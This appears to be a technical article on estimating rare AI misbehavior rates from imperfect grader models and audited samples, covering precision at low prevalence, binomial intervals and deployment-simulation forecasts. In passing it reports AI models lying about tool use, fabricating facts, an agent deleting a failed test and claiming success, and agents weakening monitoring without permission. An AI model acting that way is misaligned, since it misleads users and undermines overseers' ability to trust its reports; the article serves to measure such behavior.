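# Estimating Rare AI Misbehavior Rates from Imperfect Classifiers and Audited Samples

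## Why most flags are false when misbehavior is rare

The prevalence of a misbehavior is the share of units in a given body of traffic in which the behavior occurs. For example, the behavior might be lying to a user about having run a web search, the traffic might be one month of chatbot conversations, and the unit might be a single reply, a whole conversation, a session or a user. Whoever reports a rate has to define the behavior, traffic and unit first, because the rate depends on each of them. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for the share of a population that has a disease, and content platforms use it for the share of views that go to content that breaks their policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that measures this share daily for a given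 policy.

Measured rates of misbehavior in language models are low. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report that, per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced 3.7 with disallowed content about self-harm, 11.4 about non-violent wrongdoing, 63.4 with harassment and 110.2 with sexual content. Finding even one case at rates this low takes a lot of reading. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case only if the true rate is about 0.003% or more.

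A careful human reader's verdict is usually more trustworthy than a classifier's, though people also err and disagree with one another. But at three minutes each, a million conversations would take 50,000 hours to read, about 25 years of one person's working time. Reading a random sample of 2,000 is feasible, but if one conversation in 10,000 is bad, a sample of that size will contain no bad conversations about 82% of the time. User complaints also miss cases. Dobi and colleagues note that many harms go unreported and that some users never report content they went looking for.

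An automated grader, also called a judge or monitor, is usually a language model with a written rubric, and it can read everything. Dobi and colleagues found that labeling with a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human review. But graders make mistakes, and Williams and colleagues warn that theirs "may be imperfect". When the behavior is rare, even a small share of mistakes is enough for false flags to outnumber real cases.

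### Sensitivity, false positives and precision

Most graders can produce a score for each transcript. The developer picks a threshold, and the grader flags every transcript that scores at or above it. A flag is a positive label, whether or not it is correct. Sensitivity is the share of transcripts with misbehavior that the grader flags at that threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of transcripts without misbehavior that it flags, and specificity is one minus that rate.

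Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so a developer who wants fewer misses has to accept more false alarms. Changing a grader's prompt can have the same effect. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as graders and found that requiring them to quote evidence for a verdict reduced misses on explicit safety violations but sharply increased false alarms.

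Both rates describe how the grader responds to a case, given whether it is real misbehavior. Someone reviewing flags instead needs the precision, which is the share of flags that are real cases. Precision depends on how common the behavior is as well as on the grader.

To derive it, let $N$ be the number of units, $\pi$ the prevalence, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate. There are $\pi N$ bad units, of which the grader flags $s\pi N$. There are $(1-\pi)N$ innocent units, of which it flags $f(1-\pi)N$. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags, and $N$ cancels:

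$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. Dividing true flags by false ones gives a version that is easier to carry in the head:

$$\frac{\text{true flags}}{\text{false flags}} = \frac{s}{f}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The grader contributes only the ratio $s/f$. Everything else comes from the traffic.

### One million conversations

To illustrate the formula, we use a running example in which a developer has one million conversations, of which 100 are bad, so the prevalence is 0.01%. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The developer can also pay for 2,000 audits. In each audit, a person reviews one conversation, and their verdict serves as the reference label.

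The grader flags 90 of the 100 bad conversations and 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999. So 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of 0.9%. Checking every flag would take five times the audit budget. Anyone who used the flag rate as the misbehavior rate would report 1.01% instead of 0.01%, about 100 times too high.

A better grader helps, but it has to be very much better:

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Flag rate as a multiple of the true rate |
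|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 101 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 1.9 |

Precision reaches 50% only when the false-positive rate falls to about $s\pi$, here 0.009%, which is close to the prevalence. Sensitivity matters far less, because a grader that caught every instance of misbehavior but kept the 1% false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 1.0%.

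Dobi and colleagues derive the same asymmetry for the rate. When a behavior is rare, the relative error of the raw count is approximately $f/\pi - (1 - s + f)$. Missed cases can lower the count by at most 100%, but the term $f/\pi$ has no upper limit. At a prevalence $\pi$ of 0.1%, a false-positive rate $f$ of 0.1% makes about half of all positives false. The Pinterest team therefore tunes its prompts to minimize false positives, with sensitivity $s$ as a constraint.

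The same problem arises in medicine and computer security. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a medical example in which one person in 1,000 is ill and the test has a 1% false-positive rate. About 11 people in 1,000 then test positive, and 10 of them are healthy. Psychologists call ignoring the rarity of a condition when judging such results the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* argues that the rarity of break-ins makes the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for a system that watches for them.

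A false-positive rate of 1% is optimistic by the standard of published tests. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models on grading conversations between people and AI companions. Their false-positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9% and GPT-5.4 at 26%. The best detector of rogue agents in *StepShield* (2026) is a language model with 95.4% sensitivity and a 5.6% false-positive rate. On a test set where 8.1% of the cases are rogue, a share *StepShield* treats as realistic, 60% of the detector's flags are correct. If only one case in 10,000 were rogue, the same detector's precision would be 0.17%, or one real case in about 590 flags.

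Ordinary traffic may well be easier to grade than these test sets. Much of it is recipes and spreadsheets, which contain little that a grader could mistake for deception or violence. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the innocent traffic as well as the grader. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors of agents that an attacker has redirected through planted instructions. They held the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of difficult innocent cases, and one detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

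### What accuracy and AUROC hide

Accuracy is the share of all units that a grader labels correctly. In the running example it is 99.0%. A grader that never flags anything would catch no misbehavior but score 99.99%, because it would label all 999,900 innocent conversations correctly.

Test sets add to the confusion because they usually contain so many bad cases. On a set that is half bad and half innocent, the grader in the running example would have a precision of 98.9%, but the same grader's precision in the traffic is 0.9%. Yang and colleagues, for example, pair each of 1,505 bad cases with an innocent one. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets.

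Yang and colleagues sensibly report misses and false alarms separately, so anyone can put those two rates into the formula with a different prevalence. But 1,505 innocent cases are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely enough for behavior this rare. A grader with a true false-positive rate of 0.01% would raise no false alarms on them about 86% of the time, and a grader with a rate of 0.1% would raise none about 22% of the time.

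Researchers often prefer to score graders by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad unit scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This probability doesn't depend on prevalence. The area also averages over false-positive rates from zero to 100%, but at a prevalence of one in 10,000, a grader needs a rate below about 0.01% for most of its flags to be correct. That range is a ten-thousandth of the plot's width, so it can add at most 0.0001 to the area. Two graders could both have an AUROC of 0.98 even if one catches most bad units in that range and the other catches none.

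One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested has an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With the same error rates and one attack in 10,000 sessions, the formula gives about 2,500 false alerts for every true one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) evaluates monitors that use an agent's internal activations. One of them reaches an AUROC of 0.957 but catches only 64% of cases at a threshold meant to hold false positives to 5%. In the running example, a 5% false positive rate would flag about 50,000 innocent conversations.

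More useful reports give sensitivity at a stated, very low false-positive rate, or precision at a stated prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does the latter, assuming that 8% of cases are bad. That figure comes from the share of malicious user queries in real traffic, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy, and it is 800 times the prevalence in the running example.

Benchmarks are more reliable when they rank graders. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that check citations, finds that about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 are false at a 2% base rate, but argues that the tools rank in the same order at any prevalence. The algebra supports this, since the grader with the higher $s/f$ always has the higher precision. The argument assumes that deployment cases resemble those in the benchmark. When Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on agents whose tools were mostly absent from the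 training data, the ranking reversed.

### Finding cases and estimating a rate

Whether a precision of 0.9% is too low depends on how the flags are used. A developer who wants to suspend an account or repair a particular conversation has to act on individual flags, and 111 of every 112 would be wrong. People would have to check each one, and in *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski doubts that this is practical for anyone who uses a language model to track large numbers of rare events every day.

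Estimating a rate requires knowing how many conversations are bad, but not which ones, so a grader can make many errors as long as their frequency is known. If the grader had a sensitivity of exactly 90% and a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, then 10,089 flags would imply 100 bad conversations. However, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the rate were 0.99% instead of 1%, the same number of flags would imply 212 bad conversations.

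The weak grader is also useful because it concentrates the bad cases, with 90 of the 100 in the flagged 1% of traffic. If the developer used all 2,000 audits on randomly chosen flags, they would find about 18 real cases on average, compared with 0.2 in a random sample of the same size from all traffic.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, treat prevalence estimation as a separate task and reach a similar view. They argue that a weak classifier can still give correct estimates, but that these are less certain and lose more accuracy when the classifier behaves differently on the calibration data and the data it is used on. They applied their approach to toxic comments on news topics, which they estimated at roughly 8% to 13% of comments, so their results provide little evidence of how well it works at a rate of one in 10,000.

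A classifier with low sensitivity has the opposite problem, because it misses most of the misbehavior that occurs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge of transaction agents that recognized only about a fifth of defect patterns and flagged nothing on one dataset. With zero flags, there is no count to scale up into an estimate, and the paper concludes that zero flags cannot bound the true rate without human data. If the judge's sensitivity were known, zero flags over many units would give an upper bound on the rate, but measuring sensitivity requires human labels.

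Several methods combine a grader with a limited number of human audits to estimate a rate, and they differ in how wide a confidence interval they give and how far it can be trusted. In a random audit, people read a plain random sample without using the grader. Williams and colleagues report uncorrected grader counts, keeping the grading procedure the same before and after a release. Error-rate correction measures the grader's mistakes on a calibration set, meaning units with both a grader label and a human one, and adjusts the count. Grader-guided sampling uses the scores only to choose what people review, then weights each reviewed unit by the inverse of its chance of selection. Combined estimators use the grader's labels on all the traffic and remove their bias using human labels on a sample. For behavior too rare to appear in any sample of traffic that people could feasibly review, researchers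 can draw failures from the model itself. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which fail far more often, and use them to estimate probabilities of harmful output around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

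## Auditing a plain random sample

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to draw conversations at random, have people read them, and report the share that are bad. If every conversation has the same chance of selection, that share equals the true rate on average. The estimate doesn't use the grader, so nobody needs to know its sensitivity or false-positive rate, or assume that either stayed the same when the traffic changed. Readers can also find kinds of misbehavior that the grader never flags. One reading can cover many behaviors, since a person looking for lies about web searches can also note harassment.

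The method still needs correct human verdicts and a truly random sample. Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT traffic uniformly but excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts and conversations with file attachments, so their rates describe only the remaining traffic.

However, a random sample contains very few bad conversations. In the running example, the 82% of samples with no bad conversations give an estimate of zero. Another 16% contain exactly one, which makes the estimate 0.05%, five times too high, and the remaining 2% overshoot by more. The useful result for the developer to report is the interval around the estimate.

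### The rule of three

Suppose people read $n$ conversations and find nothing. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 2,000 audits, the limit is 0.15%, or 15 times the true rate in the running example. A 99% limit is about $4.6/n$.

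Doctors use the rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also require it for side effects that did not appear in trials, but the results can make these side effects seem more common than they are.

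The limit shows which rates the data make implausible, but it is a poor best guess. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe a case in which the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives in the same screening program. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate is at most 0.023%. Using that limit in the formula for precision gives the baby a less than 2% chance of having the disorder. Their best estimate of the false-positive rate, one in 14,000, gives about 5%, so the cautious limit had made the disorder look less likely than it was.

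### Four intervals for a small count

If the readers find $x$ cases in $n$ audits, the developer needs a more general interval. The usual textbook choice is the Wald interval, which takes the observed share $\hat p = x/n$ and goes 1.96 estimated standard errors to either side:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$$

When $x$ is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 0%. In the running example, the interval misses the true rate for this reason 82% of the time, so a nominal 95% interval has 18% coverage.

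Larger samples don't reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that at a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 units but 79.2% with 592. At 592, the interval computed from a single positive ends just below 0.5%, so every sample with one positive produces an interval that excludes the true rate. Many textbooks allow the Wald interval once the expected number of positives, $np$, is at least 5. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still fall to 87.5% under that rule, and checking the rule requires knowing the true rate $p$.

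The Wilson interval contains every rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from $p$ instead of $\hat p$. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with $z = 1.96$, gives

$$\frac{x + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{x(1-\hat p) + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which $x$ or fewer positives would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which $x$ or more would. With no positives, the upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$. This is higher than the rule of three's $3/n$ because the two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side, rather than 5%.

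The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior for the rate, whose density is highest near 0 and 1. After $x$ positives in a sample of $n$, the posterior is Beta($x$ + ½, $n - x$ + ½). The interval is the middle 95% of the posterior, with the lower limit set to zero when $x$ is zero.

For 2,000 audits, the four methods give these 95% intervals:

| Interval | No cases found | 1 case (0.05%) | 5 cases (0.25%) |
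|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | below 0% to 0.148% | 0.031% to 0.469% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.192% | 0.009% to 0.283% | 0.107% to 0.584% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 0.184% | 0.001% to 0.278% | 0.081% to 0.582% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 0.126% | 0.005% to 0.233% | 0.095% to 0.547% |

At the true rate of 0.01%, the last three all have a coverage of about 98%, because each contains the true rate whenever the sample has zero or one bad conversations. Wilson's high coverage here is partly luck. Its interval for one positive starts at 0.0088%, so if 88 of the million conversations were bad instead of 100, that interval would narrowly miss the true rate and coverage would drop to 84%. Brown and colleagues locate this dip at 0.1765 expected positives, close to the running example's 0.2. The Jeffreys interval also has dips near zero, which they attribute partly to its low upper limit when the sample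 has no positives. To fix this, they replace that limit with $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, the Clopper-Pearson limit.

Brown and colleagues nevertheless call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on guaranteed coverage. They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40, and Agresti-Coull, a simplified relative of Wilson, for larger ones. However, their comparison averages coverage over all rates from 0 to 100%, and misbehavior rates are close to 0, where the dips in coverage occur.

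Clopper-Pearson is the better default when there are few or no positives. Its coverage never falls below the stated confidence level, and this guarantee barely raises the upper limit, which matters most for a safety claim. With no positives, its upper limit is lower than Wilson's. The choice matters less as the number of positives grows. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) simulated an event with a probability of one in a million. With five expected events, coverage was 87.0% for Wald, 96.3% for Wilson and 98.0% for Clopper-Pearson. With ten, the figures were 92.6%, 96.3% and 97.5%.

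Wilson can be a reasonable choice when reading each unit takes a lot of work. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, asked how many units each method needs at a rate of one in 10,000 to keep coverage within two points of 95% and the margin of error to at most 75% of the rate. Wilson needs 75,000 and Clopper-Pearson needs 160,000. But this test counts coverage above 97% as a failure, which a developer trying to bound a harm may not mind. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) proposes a compromise that adjusts the Clopper-Pearson interval to have the right coverage on average over the rates the user considers likely. It does better than Wilson or Jeffreys near zero, but its coverage may be poor if the true rate is far from what the user expected.

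All four formulas assume that every unit had the same chance of selection, so they do not apply directly to weighted samples.

### Smoothing a count of zero

Sometimes a developer needs a single number that is not zero, for instance to say how many times more common a behavior has become. Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate from $K$ positives in $N$ units as

$$\frac{K + \tfrac12}{N + 1}$$

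This estimate is the mean of the Bayesian posterior distribution behind the Jeffreys interval. Because it is never exactly zero, it keeps ratios finite and avoids the infinite penalty that the scoring rule gives a forecast of zero if a case occurs.

The extra half makes up the whole estimate when the audit finds no positives, though it makes no practical difference when there are many. Zero cases in 2,000 audits give an estimate of 0.025%, or 0.05% under the other common prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. In the running example, the smoothed estimate averages 0.035%, which is 3.5 times the true rate. One of the comparison forecasts for GPT-5.4 had a similar problem. Three earlier models had produced no unsafe outputs on a set of difficult prompts about extremism, so their smoothed rates depended only on how many prompts OpenAI had tested.

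Winkler and colleagues argue that a prior with this much influence should contain real information. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, well above the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. A prior centered on the old risk lowers the 95% limit to 0.11%. A developer could likewise center a prior on the previous model's rate, but that assumes the new model behaves much like the old one, which is often what the audit is meant to test.

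### How many audits a useful estimate takes

To plan a sample, set the Wald margin of error equal to a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rate and solve for $n$:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \varepsilon p \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2\,p}$$

For a margin of plus or minus 50%, the required sample is about $15/p$. At a rate of one in 10,000, that is about 154,000 conversations, 77 times the budget in the running example. Reading them at three minutes each would take one person nearly four years. If the developer cares only about this particular million conversations, not the wider traffic they represent, about 133,000 would be enough.

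The relative precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the expected number of positives, $np$. At any low rate, a margin of 50% of the rate takes about 15 positives, 20% takes 96, and 10% takes 384. Auditing 2,000 conversations yields 15 positives only if the behavior occurs in about one conversation in 130. None of the 20 misbehaviors that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.4 was that common. The most frequent was presenting information as true when the model's own reasoning indicated otherwise, which occurred in 322 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 310.

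The margin of error has to be set relative to the rate. McGrath and Burke show that at a rate of one in 10,000, a fixed margin of 0.04 percentage points, four times that rate, leads to a sample of only 2,400 units, and the resulting Wald intervals contain the true rate 21% of the time. They recommend a relative margin between 10% and 50%. The planner also has to guess $p$ in advance, and if the true rate is a tenth of the guess, a sample planned for 15 positives will contain one or two. Comparing two rates takes a separate calculation.

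### Ruling out behaviors nobody has thought of

A large enough random sample can also support a claim about unknown behaviors. Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behavior occurred in ChatGPT at or above a "detectable-incidence threshold". They searched about 700,000 sampled turns with an automated audit because there were too many for people to read.

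They assumed that the audit would find any new type that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. They wanted no more than a 5% chance that any type above the threshold would occur too rarely in the sample to be sure of detection. The chance that at least one of ten types falls short is no greater than the sum of the ten separate chances, a rule called the union bound. Each type therefore gets a tenth of the 5%, and the threshold $\theta_\star$ is the smallest rate that satisfies

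$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta_\star) < 10] \le \frac{0.05}{10} = 0.005$$

A behavior expected 20 times in a sample of 700,000, a rate of 0.00286%, has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The rule of three would have given 0.0004% for the same sample. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten occurrences instead of one, which raises the threshold to 0.0022% for a single type, and the rest comes from allowing for ten types.

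The audit found no new type of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. This rules out new types with rates above 0.003% if we assume perfect recall, meaning that the audit never misses a type that occurs ten or more times. If the audit instead detected each occurrence independently with a probability of one in five, and needed ten detections to identify a type, the threshold would be five times as high, at 0.014%.

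Misses of the same behavior are unlikely to be independent, though. If an audit cannot recognize a certain kind of deception, it will miss every example, however large the sample. With ten new types at the threshold, even a 10% chance of overlooking each type completely, independently of the others, would raise the chance of missing at least one from the guaranteed 5% to about 67%. Medical reviewers face the same difficulty, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the search for side effects was, as well as how many patients took part.

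The evidence on the audit's recall is thin. Williams and colleagues report that it would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They call this "limited positive evidence about sensitivity" because it concerns one relatively common behavior. Calculator hacking later occurred in 11 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2, about 4 times the threshold, and in 35 of every 100,000 with GPT-5.4, about 12 times the threshold. The audited sample would contain far fewer examples of a behavior just above the threshold.

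## Reporting a fixed grader's count without correction

A developer can also skip the human audits and report the share of traffic that the grader flags. This would be misleading with the grader in the running example, whose flag rate is about 100 times the true rate. Those who report raw counts use a better grader. They validate it once, freeze its prompt and the model that runs it, and apply it the same way to every sample.

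The argument for reporting an uncorrected count is that it may be accurate enough for the decision at hand. A release decision rarely depends on whether a behavior occurs in 10 or 14 of every 100,000 replies, but it may well depend on whether the figure is 10 or 1,000. Williams and colleagues take this view and care mainly about multiplicative errors large enough to change the expected incidence of a harm. Many decisions also compare two models, and if the grader makes the same mistakes on both, they might cancel. Correction also requires human labels and is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate.

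### Simulating a release

Before OpenAI released a new model, Williams and colleagues wanted to forecast how often it would misbehave in ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, starts from real conversations with an earlier model. They pick a user message at random, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply. The forecast is the share of these replies that a grader flags. After the release, they run the same grader on the new model's replies to real users.

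The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length, and it labeled only the last reply in each conversation. It looked for 20 categories of behavior, of which eleven are kinds of disallowed content and most of the other nine are kinds of misalignment, such as claiming to be working in the background. For those nine, the grader also received the chain of thought, the text in which the model being graded reasons before replying.

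The team reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. They state that the resulting rates "refer to outputs of these fixed measurement procedures". Keeping the procedure fixed matters when comparing models. OpenAI had changed some graders since GPT-5's original system card, so the team had to recompute GPT-5's scores on an older test before comparing them with later models' scores.

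Simulated conversations also look real to a model, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and close to 100% of conventional tests as evaluations.

### How close the forecasts came

Three releases and 20 categories give 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates. On a logarithmic scale their correlation was 0.91. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from nearly perfect to useless:

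| Flags per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did well at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Where the observed rate of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5 times, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses were ties on extremism, where both models scored zero. Without those ties, it was right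 in 7 of 10 cases. When smaller changes were included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

Forecasting the size of the rate was harder. The team's main preregistered hypothesis was that simulation would beat a forecast of no change, which reuses the previous model's observed rate. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the data didn't support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). A big loss on fabricated facts and a big gain on lying about tools nearly offset each other, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The result was also sensitive to the inputs, since the p-value was 0.20 before the team corrected a transcription error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268.

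Williams and colleagues point out that simulation beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI argues that these categories matter most for a release decision. That is reasonable, but the comparison favors simulation, because a forecast of no change is necessarily off by at least that factor in all 11. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much.

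Simulation gave better rate estimates than the Challenging Prompts baseline in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team fixed an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmatory.

The simulation's worst prediction was for calculator hacking. It implied that calculator hacking would become about six times rarer with GPT-5.4, but the behavior became three times more common. To find out why, the team simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from that model's own deployment. The simulated and observed rates then came from the same kind of conversations, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. The environment explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

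The team suspects the main cause was that its sampling pipeline differed from the one that serves users, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a coding agent may depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. For internal coding sessions, they gave a second model access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool calls, and had it imitate the tools' responses. When a GPT-5.4 model was asked to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without those aids.

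### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot get OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public dataset of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of them. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Results on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

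Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When the team withheld it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll, who added o3 and GPT-5 to the comparison, report an average error of 3.6 with the chain of thought and 4.0 without it. Some categories differed much more than the average, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. OpenAI's definition of fabricated facts requires the chain of thought to indicate that the information is untrue, so a grader that can't see the chain of thought cannot apply the definition.

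Across the five models, the correlation between WildChat and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. This is just about good enough to distinguish a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 replies from one that occurs once in 1,000, but not to set a release threshold at 10 per 100,000.

Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six misalignment categories most closely tied to agents that use tools as for the other categories. That figure cannot be on the same scale as the average of 3.6, because these six are most of the study's eight misalignment categories. A large gap is still plausible, because two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled contain at most two user messages.

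### A judge built to avoid false alarms

Researchers at Transluce, an organization that studies AI behavior, applied fixed graders to 8,600 coding-agent sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026). Some sessions came from SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of real coding sessions linked to public GitHub repositories, and the rest came from Transluce's internal use. One behavior the researchers measured was overselling success, as when an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the tests as converted. The other was monitor evasion, which means weakening a review or monitoring process without the user's permission.

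The team chose these behaviors after reading individual sessions. For each one, they gave the model Claude Fable an informal description, along with annotated transcripts that contained the behavior and finished rubrics for unrelated behaviors. Fable expanded the description into a definition, a decision procedure, worked examples and an output format. People then reviewed these and rewrote them where necessary.

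The resulting judge gives each session up to three labels. It decides whether the behavior is present, whether that verdict was a "tough call", and whether the behavior was "severe". Severe cases are either flagrant, meaning blatant and persistent or showing malicious intent, or consequential, such as pushing unreviewed code directly to production. The team particularly wanted to avoid false positives among severe cases, and their headline rates count only those:

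| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

A 95% interval for the rate of monitor evasion in SWE-chat is about 1.5% to 2.3%, but it accounts only for sampling error. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions, about half of the flags would be false, and the true rate would lie well outside the interval.

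Transluce's own sessions provide some evidence that the judge is better than that. A grader's false-positive rate can't be much higher than its total flag rate, since false flags are part of the total. The 0.0% flag rate for monitor evasion means at most one flag in 3,671 sessions, so the upper 95% limit on the false-positive rate is about 0.15%. If the judge did as well on SWE-chat, fewer than one in ten of its flags there would be false. However, strangers' sessions may contain more borderline behavior than those of a small research team.

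Zhang warns against comparing rates between models in the study, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Using the same judge throughout does not solve this problem. Having different models continue the same conversations in simulation reduces it.

### Which errors cancel in a comparison

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests. The algebra only partly supports the usual defense of imperfect tests, which is that they are equally imperfect for both models.

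With sensitivity $s$, false-positive rate $f$ and a low prevalence $\pi$, the grader flags a share of about $s\pi + f$. Suppose the prevalence changes to $R\pi$ and the grader's error rates stay the same. The relative change in flags is then

$$\frac{sR\pi + f}{s\pi + f} - 1 = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f}\,(R - 1)$$

The fraction on the right is the grader's precision before the change. The apparent relative rise is therefore the true rise multiplied by the precision. In the running example the prevalence is 10 per 100,000. If it doubled to 20, a grader with 90% sensitivity would show the following, with all counts per 100,000 conversations:

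| False-positive rate | Flags before | Flags after | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 18 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 90% |
| 10 | 19 | 28 | 47% |
| 50 | 59 | 68 | 15% |
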